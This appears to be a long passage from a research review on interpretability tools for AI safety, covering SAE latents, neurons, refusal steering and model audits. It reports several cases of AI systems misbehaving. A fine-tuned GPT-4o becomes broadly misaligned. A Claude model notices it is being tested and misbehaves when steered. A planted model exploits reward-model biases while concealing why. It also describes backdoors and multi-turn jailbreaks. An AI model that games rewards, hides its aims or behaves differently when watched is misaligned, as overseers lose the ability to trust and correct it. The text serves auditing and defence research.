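| Classifier | Profession, Pythia-70M | Gender, Pythia-70M | Profession, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% |
| Random latents removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% |
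| Neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only input is how strongly an activation matches a list of words related to the professions. Judging from the first row, the original Pythia classifier was right about only a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

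With retraining, SHIFT did as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Without retraining, it did well in the tiny Pythia model, but in Gemma it did worse than the concept bottleneck. Removing random latents changed almost nothing, so the gain came from the person's choice of which latents to remove.

The task may have been too easy, though. In the discussion with Smith and colleagues, the SHIFT developer acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting tokens also performs well on it, which made the developer less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated cues. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up often, since a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

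That point is fair for professions, because male nurses are not hard to find, but it is less persuasive for some questions about deception. The developer's example was a model that might report either what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. To tell which, researchers need cases where the model and the user disagree and they know what the model believes. Such cases may be hard to collect.

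SHIFT also depends on the dictionary having separate latents for the cue and the concept. If the dictionary has mixed "woman" into its latent for nursing, which hedging can cause, the person in step 3 would keep that latent, and some of the bias would remain.

SAEBench later turned SHIFT into an automated test called spurious correlation removal. It covers other pairs of professions as well as product reviews, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

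score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

For SHIFT on Pythia, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The benchmark uses a probe to help choose latents without a person, but the probe is trained on labels for the unwanted cue, such as gender, and SHIFT was meant for cases without such labels. A high score is therefore evidence that the dictionary separates the two concepts, but not that a person could find the right latents by reading them.

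A related SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, uses one probe for each of several classes. It removes the latents most important for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 35 percentage points and the others fall by 2 on average, the score for that class is 0.33. The two tests can rank dictionaries differently, as they did when Chanin and colleagues reweighted their nested dictionaries.

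### Neurons as detectors and audit tools

A model's neurons can be used without training an SAE or labelling data for a probe. As part of the Anthropic Fellows research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons could do the work of SAEs and probes in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they argue that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

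Shone and Dunlap treat each neuron as a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts, because a neuron always writes to the residual stream along the same direction. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and contributions to the output.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over keyword search is some evidence that they track more than dangerous words, because a neuron that tracked only those words should do about as well as a list of them. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

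Neurons also make it easier to find what further training has changed, because each one can be compared directly with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with known hidden behaviours, and neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. Some models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Some had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, and some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

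Shone and Dunlap also examined 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the models' accuracy on a standard set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions had dropped towards chance. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most likely one on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

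In the models that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text while staying weak on other text. Their output disrupted the model's answer but left the knowledge in place. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. An auditor who saw only the high activity on cybersecurity text might think these neurons store the model's knowledge, when they keep the model from using it. Infobae notes that the study did not measure whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

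### False alarms when harm is rare

Latents, probes and neurons all face the same problem in real use, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its alarms would be correct, and its AUC would be about 0.95. Now suppose that only one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests would give:

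| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 90 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the latent would have to be active on at most about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

The tests described above are too small to establish such a low rate, even for the linear probe that performed so well at DeepMind. If a probe raised no alarms on 3,850 harmless examples, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.08%. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 780 false alarms, and only about 11% of all alarms would be correct even if the probe caught every harmful request.

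A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. The latent in the example flags about 1% of requests, which a slower and more accurate system could check. Suppose a second detector also catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Both detectors would flag the same 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so about 45% of the requests flagged by both would be harmful.

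But two detectors that respond to the same cue will make many of the same mistakes. If the first latent is active on any mention of violence and the second on any mention of weapons, both may flag the same news reports and crime novels. If the second detector flags 90% of the first one's false alarms, the share of alarms that are correct stays at 0.9%.

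## Testing candidates by changing the model's activations

Editing a text shows what a latent responds to, but the model may never use the information the latent carries. Steering and ablation can show whether the latent helps cause a behaviour. For a candidate refusal latent, steering tests whether raising its activation is enough to make the model refuse a request it would normally answer, and ablation tests whether the model still refuses a harmful request with the latent removed.

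### Controls for a steering experiment

A big enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so researchers need to steer with random latents at equal strength and see whether the candidate has a larger effect. Clamping latents to the same value can push them by different amounts. Clamping holds a latent at a fixed value c, which adds (c − f)d to the residual stream, where f is the latent's original value and d is its direction. With c = 12, a latent at 0 moves by 12 and a latent at 9 moves by only 3. Adding vectors of the same length keeps the strength equal.

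*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives an example of how much the comparison with random directions matters. Kazei steered Gemma 2 2B towards declining questions it had answered wrongly. Adding a vector about 0.3 times as long as the model's own activation vector turned 30% of the wrong answers into refusals, while random vectors of the same length turned 3% to 7%. At about 0.9 times the length, the chosen direction reached 40% but random directions reached as much as 20%, so up to half of the effect at that length could have come from the size of the added vector alone.

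Comparing a candidate with random latents is a stricter test than comparing it with random directions, because a latent's direction comes from patterns in real activations, while a random direction barely overlaps with anything the model uses.

Testing several strengths helps too, because a weak change to the activations may have no effect and a strong one may garble the text. A model that refuses every request will refuse all the harmful ones, so researchers need to count refusals of harmless requests as a control. They also need to check that the model can still do ordinary tasks such as arithmetic.

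### Amplifying a refusal latent

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, included most of these controls. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. To find candidates, they took the model's refusal of one dangerous request and listed the 52 latents active on at least two of its tokens. They then clamped each candidate's activation to 12 on 250 test prompts and chose the latent that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

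He and colleagues also began with a single refusal, but they wrote it themselves, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used one the model had written and chose among the candidate latents by their effects. Several other latents from that refusal did not increase refusals when steered at the same strength, so steering strength alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The table compares two strengths with a simpler method, instructing the model to consider safety before it answers. The jailbreaks in the third row spread a harmful request over several conversation turns.

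| | No steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

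Steering could have made the model better at recognising harm or just readier to refuse. A standard way to separate the two is

d′ = z(h) − z(s)

Here h and s are the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A general increase in readiness to refuse raises both terms and leaves d′ unchanged. Steering lowers d′ from 1.76 to 1.56 at strength 10 and 1.28 at strength 12. The safety instruction also lowers it, to 1.42. The latent is safety-relevant in the causal sense, but these results give no evidence that it tracks the model's assessment of a request.

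The losses on ordinary benchmarks are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so the losses came from wrong answers. On the multiple-choice test, the model became much more likely to pick option C, and its scores fell even in subjects unrelated to harm, such as maths.

Refusal may share mechanisms with general ability. To test this, the team amplified a latent for Western philosophy that had been active in the same refusal. The model began to discuss philosophy in answer to unrelated questions and falsely claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In some cases, its benchmark scores fell further than they had with the refusal latent. The damage therefore probably comes from steering this strongly with any latent of this kind.

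Gentler steering did less damage and still helped against one kind of attack. These attacks add an optimised string of characters to a request so that the model starts its answer by agreeing. Clamping two refusal latents to 4 cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 13%, while the model's general knowledge score fell by three points and its maths score rose slightly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the attacks work by suppressing refusal latents, which clamping prevents.

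Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar trade-off. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 12%, while the general knowledge score fell from 68% to 59%. The team proposes steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a request, which would leave most harmless conversations unsteered.

### A stylistic latent that starts a refusal

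A latent can help cause refusal without representing harm. Kazei mainly studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model that declines some questions about events after its training data ends. It nearly always starts these refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei trained a linear probe on the residual stream just before the first word of the reply to predict whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, then used a public dictionary of 32,768 latents to find which ones made up the probe's direction.

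The features turned out to be about manner of speaking. One represented hedging about the present moment, and others represented official language, polite phrasing, the word "please", the first person, and apology. Another made the word "as" more likely. It was active before all 147 refusals, but also before 49% of the 402 wrong answers.

Kazei tested the "as" latent on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding its direction once, at the last token of the prompt. When the direction was added strongly enough, the most likely first word became a refusal opening on all 30. The apology latent had been active before 97% of refusals, but adding its direction equally strongly never made the model open with "sorry". Adding the official-language latent's direction also had no visible effect on the opening.

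Only about a third of the steered replies went on to refuse. The others started with "As of 2024" or something similar and then gave an answer. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by forcing the model to start with a refusal opening, without changing its activations. This suggests that the latent works by selecting the first word, and the model then continues from there.

In this experiment the "as" latent had the causal effect, although someone browsing the dictionary for safety features would probably discard it as a surface cue and keep the apology latent. A stylistic feature can therefore be part of a safety circuit, if declining to make up an answer counts as a safety behaviour. The "as" latent is only one part of the circuit, since most steered replies did not end in refusal.

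It is not known whether the same holds when a model refuses a *harmful* request. Kazei did not test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction, but cites a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a model rarely switches to refusing once it has begun to comply. Both findings make it plausible that refusal of harmful requests can also be controlled at the opening of the reply. Another limitation is that the dictionary came from the version of Qwen3 without chat training and explained only half of the variance in these activations.

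### Predicting a latent's effects before steering

Trying every latent at every strength is slow, so several groups have looked for properties of a dictionary that predict the effects of steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) did this for refusal in *Look Before You Steer*. For each latent, they found the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest decoder directions, which measures how crowded its neighbourhood is.

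In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents in more crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength (rank correlation −0.55). The correlation was only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and there was none among the Qwen3-8B latents that responded at all.

This is probably because steering one latent also moves its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, moving the activations 3 units along one also moves them 1.2 units along the other. In the Gemma layer, the neighbours of easily steered latents aligned about 3.4 times as strongly with a general refusal direction as the neighbours of latents that were hard to steer. So some of the effect that researchers attribute to a latent may come from its neighbours.

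In Llama, all 300 candidates passed the ten-point threshold at some strength. All 300 may contribute to refusal, or strong steering in most directions may raise the refusal rate by that much. Testing random directions would have helped distinguish these explanations. Kazei's random directions in Gemma turned up to 20% of answers into refusals, although of a different kind. The controls Khan and colleagues ran concern the correlation with crowding and don't settle this question.

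Crowding may also make a latent a bad choice, because the neighbours that help with refusal could have other effects too. Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work, but Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured them for 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's direction at the last token of ordinary encyclopedia text and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the model's output scores change in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that shift noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

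Duan then tried to predict both from properties that require no steering, such as crowding, how often the latent is active, which latents are active alongside it, and how directly its direction affects the output scores. The last column shows how latents with good predictions did on new text, compared with latents with bad ones:

| Model | Most useful predictors | Latents predicted to steer cleanly |
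|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | More stable, with less collateral spread |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on the output, for collateral spread | More stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | Geometry of the encoder patterns | Somewhat less collateral spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Geometry and direct effect on the output | Less collateral spread |

The procedure worked to some extent in all four models, but no single property predicted clean steering in every one. Anyone who wants to use it has to first steer a sample of latents in their own model to learn which properties predict clean steering there.

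The measure of stability can also miss reversals in a latent's effect, which matters for safety. Suppose a latent raises the score for refusing by 1 in three texts and lowers it by 1 in a fourth. Its average effect is to raise the score, and the cosine similarities between that average and the effect in each text are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, but the mean of their absolute values is 1. Duan computed both and used the absolute version for the screening test, which would count this latent as perfectly stable even though it makes the model less likely to refuse in a quarter of cases.

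### Whether readable latents steer better

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is a good rule to steer with the latents that people can interpret. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each SAE's interpretability with the SAEBench method.

For steering, they took 100 latents per SAE and had a judge model rate the steered answers from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the answer expressed the latent's concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

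score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero, so a response that mentions cake in every line but doesn't answer the question scores zero.

Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation between readability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with several hundred active latents per token.

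Many latents hardly steer the model, which could obscure the relationship. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. They measured this as the change in the negative logarithm of that token's probability, so a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.2 is a change of 0.92 (from 0.69 to 1.61). They favoured latents with large changes in either direction. Average scores more than doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, but were still low on a scale that ends at 2. Some of the gain may be overstated, because they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best.

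With these latents, the correlation fell to 0.08 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly show that an unreadable latent steers as well as a readable one from the same dictionary. The test was also about adding topics to answers, and refusal may behave differently.

A weak link between a latent's interpretability and the size of its effect makes sense, because explanations leave out how the latent affects later layers. Auditors who first discard every latent they can't interpret may therefore lose some of the ones with the largest effects.

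### Choosing latents in groups

Researchers often steer with dozens or hundreds of latents at once, usually those with the highest scores in a contrast set. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered two models on three tasks: handling conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge, changing the sentiment of a text, and reducing toxicity. Adding more top-scoring latents raised the success rate at first, but the rate then levelled off or fell.

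They also made 32 sets by keeping the top 50 latents and drawing another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets beat the actual top 100. A few would do so by luck, but the result at least shows that rank is a rough guide within this range.

Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting. If a dictionary divides "insult" into several latents with similar directions, one may score highly because it is common in the contrast set, while the others rank low despite having much the same effect. Their method adds the nearest neighbours of the top-ranked latents, weighted by similarity. In 24 comparisons on tasks that did not involve refusal, the success rate always rose, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points and at most 4.5.

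Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, starts from how much a latent reveals about which of two collections a text comes from. If the latent is active with probability p_A in one collection and p_B in the other, the information is

j = H((p_A + p_B)/2) − H(p_A)/2 − H(p_B)/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The result is 0 bits when the two rates are equal and 1 bit when the latent separates the collections perfectly.

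This measure can't distinguish harm from a confound. In the invented contrast set discussed earlier, the command latent and the harm latent both score 0.28 bits.

Morise uses the measure differently. It estimates how a small push along each latent's direction would change the firing rates of all latents, then picks the pushes that move the model's typical state away from harmful answers and towards harmless ones. It can choose a latent that is equally common in both collections, because pushing along that latent's direction may affect other latents that are more common in one of them.

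In a test on jailbreak prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, ten latents chosen this way gave the best overall safety ratings of the steering methods compared. The differences were small, since the model's answers averaged at least 4.47 out of 5 for harmlessness in every condition. Four of the ten latents were active on dangerous content or on phrases such as "I cannot provide a", and the other six on conversational phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

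Morise thinks these six shape the surrounding conversation. The calculation may also be biased towards them. In the approximation it uses, a push changes a latent's firing rate in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the time the latent is active. This factor is about 25 times as large for a latent active half the time as for one active 1% of the time, so latents for common phrases shift more easily. Steering with only the other four would show whether the six contribute to safety or merely accompany the latents that do.

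### What a steering effect leaves open

O'Brien and colleagues say that a latent mediates a behaviour if changing the latent reliably changes the behaviour. They add that such a latent may have several meanings, and that other latents may mediate the same behaviour. The definition is useful to an engineer who wants to control the behaviour, but it doesn't cover whether the latent influences the behaviour when the model runs without steering.

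Besides the probe's direction and the "as" latent, Kazei computed another direction by optimising a vector to make a refusal opening as likely as possible. All three turned most wrong answers into replies with a refusal opening, although the angles between them ranged from 50° to 81°. The optimised direction needed the smallest change to the activations, but because it came from optimisation, its success is no evidence that the model ever uses it. A latent's success, by itself, is therefore no evidence that the model uses that latent.

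Steering results are also hard to interpret when the push is stronger than a normal activation. The "as" latent's average value before a refusal was 268, while steering had almost no effect at 200 and its full effect at 750. If the dictionary's directions have length 1, as is common in SAEs of this type, the latent's usual contribution is near the bottom of the range that makes a difference, and it may well produce a normal refusal only in combination with other latents. Pushing in the opposite direction has a similar problem. Kazei's strongest backward push along the probe's direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, but it was 2,000 units long, so it did much more than cancel a normal activation.

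Tests using values that occur naturally would give better evidence. A researcher could take a request that the model refuses and a similar one that it answers, copy the latent's value from the first into the second, and see whether the model now refuses. The researcher could also ablate the latent in the refused request and see whether the model now answers. If both changes work and the same changes to random latents don't, it is reasonable to say that the latent normally helps cause refusal on requests like these.

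### Why a null result does not clear a latent

A failed test is no more conclusive than a successful one, because other latents can produce the same behavior when one is removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for the latents behind refusal in two open chat models. They first collected a large pool of latents related to refusal, then discarded those whose removal made little difference, and finally looked for others that interacted with the ones that remained.

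Some of the latents that mattered had been inactive on the very requests where they mattered. They became active only after the researchers removed others, and then kept the refusal going. An invented case with one main latent and one backup shows what this does to a test:

| Removed | Main latent | Backup latent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | active | inactive | refusal |
| Main latent | removed | active | refusal |
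| Backup latent | active | removed | refusal |
| Both | removed | removed | compliance |

Ablating either latent alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is safety-relevant. A search for latents active on refused requests would also miss the backup. Feature splitting can cause a similar failure, since removing one of several near-copies leaves the rest in place.

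Most of Prakash and colleagues' final latents had explanations about programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. The researchers suggest that the explanations may be poor, or that the latents represent general grammatical structure. Given Kazei's "as" latent, it is also plausible that some of them handle the wording of a refusal. Removing basic grammar can also break a model's answers, so each latent would need a test on harmless text before being called part of a safety circuit.

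A latent can also appear to have no effect because the activations were changed too little. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of Khan and colleagues' candidates failed to raise refusals by ten points at any strength they tried. Yet these latents did affect refusals, since a strong change in the opposite direction lowered them substantially.

Sometimes these tests measure the model's behavior inaccurately. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. At the highest steering strength, where the text was often incoherent, the phrase search and the judge agreed only half the time.

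The measured effect also depends on the choice of prompts. O'Brien and colleagues' latent raised refusals of harmful requests from 58% to 96% on one dataset, but only from 90.5% to 94% on another, because the model already refused nearly all the requests there. A team that had used only the second dataset might have concluded that the latent has no effect.

An ablation may also leave part of the feature in the reconstruction error. Before ruling out a latent, researchers can remove it together with its nearest neighbours, check which other latents become active in response, and repeat the test on requests the model only just refuses.

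## Finding safety-relevant features in audits of whole models

Steering and ablation can test a latent once someone has picked it. Auditors of a whole model first have to find the latent, possibly among millions, and may not know which behaviour to look for. The published audits differ in how much the auditors knew at the start. If they had already seen the behaviour, finding a matching latent may help explain it but is weaker evidence that the method could discover a problem nobody suspected.

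### Ranking latents by how much training changed them

Auditors can shorten the list by comparing two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning. In this method, called model diffing, they run both versions on the same texts, read the activations through one dictionary, and calculate for each latent

Δ_i = (average of f_i in the later version) − (average of f_i in the earlier version)

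They then read the latents with the largest changes and steer with them to see which affect behaviour.

Differences in wording can produce a high score when researchers compare harmful with harmless text, but not when they run both versions of a model on the same prompts. However, training also changes a model's style, and averaging dilutes rare activations. A formatting latent whose activation rises a little on many tokens can therefore outrank a deception latent whose activation rises a lot on a few.

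### Persona latents in emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang's team at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on bad advice. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, one model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

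The team's dictionary had 2.1 million latents. They measured each latent's average change on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept 1,000 candidates with large increases. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, then adjusted the strength for each promising latent so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. This left the ten latents that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

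The size of the increase was useful for discarding most of the dictionary, but it was a poor guide to which of the remaining latents affected behaviour. The most effective of the ten latents on the final list ranked tenth by increase. None of the nine ranked above it made the list, while latents ranked 340th, 401st and 573rd did.

Wang and colleagues called the most effective latent "toxic persona". It was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The subtraction is a useful check because the team had selected the latents by their effect on the original model, and some could have scored well there by chance.

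Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and two were labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". Someone reading only the labels would probably have discarded those two as nuisances. The team suggests that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the ones likely to give it. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the fine-tuned model does too.

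OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation fell most after the same kind of fine-tuning, which a ranking by increases alone would have missed. Several represented helpful assistants, and steering experiments linked them to aligned behaviour. The persona latents are probably not specific to GPT-4o, since *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes similar ones in Llama and Qwen models.

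The team already knew about the misbehaviour and knew that a short, narrow fine-tuning had caused it. They also had prompts that produced it and a grader that detected it. To see how much the method depended on this, they repeated the ranking using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have recognised them by reading all 100, but would have had no measure of misalignment for testing them by steering.

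The toxic persona latent also gave some early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice and 75% for code. However, low activation doesn't rule out misalignment, because the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, and some of these gave mildly misaligned and often incoherent answers.

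### Evaluation-awareness latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used the same approach before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, in what it believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document about the model's abilities and risks, compares an early version from the chat-training stage with the final one. The team used several sets of text, including "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and ordinary chat questions as a control. These latents increased most:

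| Rank | Honeypots | Financial crime tests | Ordinary chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content | Sexual role-play | Start of a user's prompt |
| 2 | AI refusals and cautious language | Harmful "how to" requests | Colon after the user's label at the start of a chat |
| 3 | Fragments of words | Fake or suspicious content | Fragments of mathematical and technical terms |
| 4 | Document formatting | Colons after field names in JSON, a data format | Colons after user labels |
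| 5 | Harmful "how to" requests | Conversational and narrative text | First word of a user's message |

Many of these are nuisances for an audit, and the chat column shows how much of the change concerned format. The "fake content" latent stood out because it was in the top ten for all four kinds of misalignment test. In the honeypot tests, the team measured it only on the prompts, so it could not have been responding to the model's own remarks that it was being tested.

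Anthropic chose four latents to investigate further, for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text, and the Rationalist movement together with AI safety. People labelled these four, while a language model labelled most of the others. The choice involved some judgement. The team did not later steer the sexual role-play latent, although it rose most on the financial crime tests and was in the top ten on two of the other three kinds of misalignment test. The latent's label may be wrong, or it may respond to role-play in general, which would fit the idea that the model increasingly treated the tests as fiction.

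The team then steered against these four latents, six others related to fiction or simulation, and four directions computed from pairs of prompts. Without steering, the model's output in over 80% of the 100 honeypots included remarks that it was being tested, and the model never misbehaved. Steering against each latent or direction reduced such remarks, and in some cases led to misaligned actions in up to 8% or 9% of honeypots. Steering with ten random latents, using vectors of the same length, reduced the remarks less and caused no misaligned actions.

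This control makes it unlikely that just any strong push would have caused the larger effects. It is less informative about the smallest effects, because a rate of 1% is one misaligned action in 100 runs, which could be chance when the team tried 14 directions. The team also matched the length of the random latents' vectors only to that of the other latents' vectors, not to the directions from prompt pairs, which it scaled differently.

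Steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent on 50 research sabotage prompts, but the rate stayed at zero on the financial crime tests. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions combined awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, in which case steering against them would weaken both.

To see whether the four latents mattered without steering, the team tested them on 1,000 replies from the earlier version of the model. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the latents' activations predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, and their activations on the prompts alone predicted them even less well. The latents therefore explain little of the variation in the model's normal behaviour.

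This audit was partly discovery and partly confirmation, because the ranking did not use labels for evaluation awareness, but the team had already noticed the model mentioning tests more often as training went on. The team found no deception or secrecy latents among those that changed, but warned that this doesn't rule out deception, since such latents might be missing from the dictionary or their changes might be too small to rank highly.

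Later audits added other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic steered the model with directions from prompts that did or didn't tell it that it was being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to an outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic also scanned training transcripts for latent activations in the 99th percentile. One latent, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active on words such as "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

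Scanning lets auditors find episodes they didn't know to look for, but it produces many alarms if they watch many latents. The guilt latent might also respond to moral vocabulary, so a person still has to read the flagged transcripts.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

Researchers can test auditing methods against a known answer by planting a secret in a model. Marks and colleagues created such a model in 2025 for an auditing game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and uses it to test new tools.

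The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Part of its training text described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The biases included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while concealing why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting flaws in reward models, not just that it adds chocolate to recipes.

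Success in earlier versions of the audit depended heavily on access to the training data. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, is a simple way to use this data. In a discussion of SAE research, Marks said it was a good baseline in the auditing game. It works well because the secret is written in the training text, so a search for "reward model" quickly finds documents about the Oxford study. His main conclusion was that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

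SAEs may have succeeded earlier for much the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that, in a previous study by Bricken and colleagues, AI auditing agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. The frequency rule would predict this, since a concept missing from the SAE's training text is unlikely to get its own latent. But an auditor who has the right documents to train on could also search them directly.

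In the 2026 version, the SAE was trained only on general text. With it, the agents found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. The chocolate latent, a nuisance in most searches, was a clue here, but it did not explain why the model kept adding chocolate. Giving agents the SAE did not reliably improve their results, whether or not they had access to the training data.

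Agents did better when they could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the Oxford documents, than when they could search all the training data. When they could search everything, they tended to look in the later chat-training data, because they expected misalignment to come from there.

The agents knew there was a misalignment to explain, though not what it was. The way it was planted may also have made the auditing game easier. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in *AuditBench* and found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made auditing harder still.

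### Natural language autoencoders

The new tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in the game replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. A verbalizer reads one activation vector h and writes a short description z. A reconstructor reads only z and tries to recreate the vector. Training lowers the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

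where AR is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. In the finished NLAs, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

This loss doesn't require readable text, so the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and used a penalty to discourage it from moving far from their style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the penalty is meant to prevent descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand.

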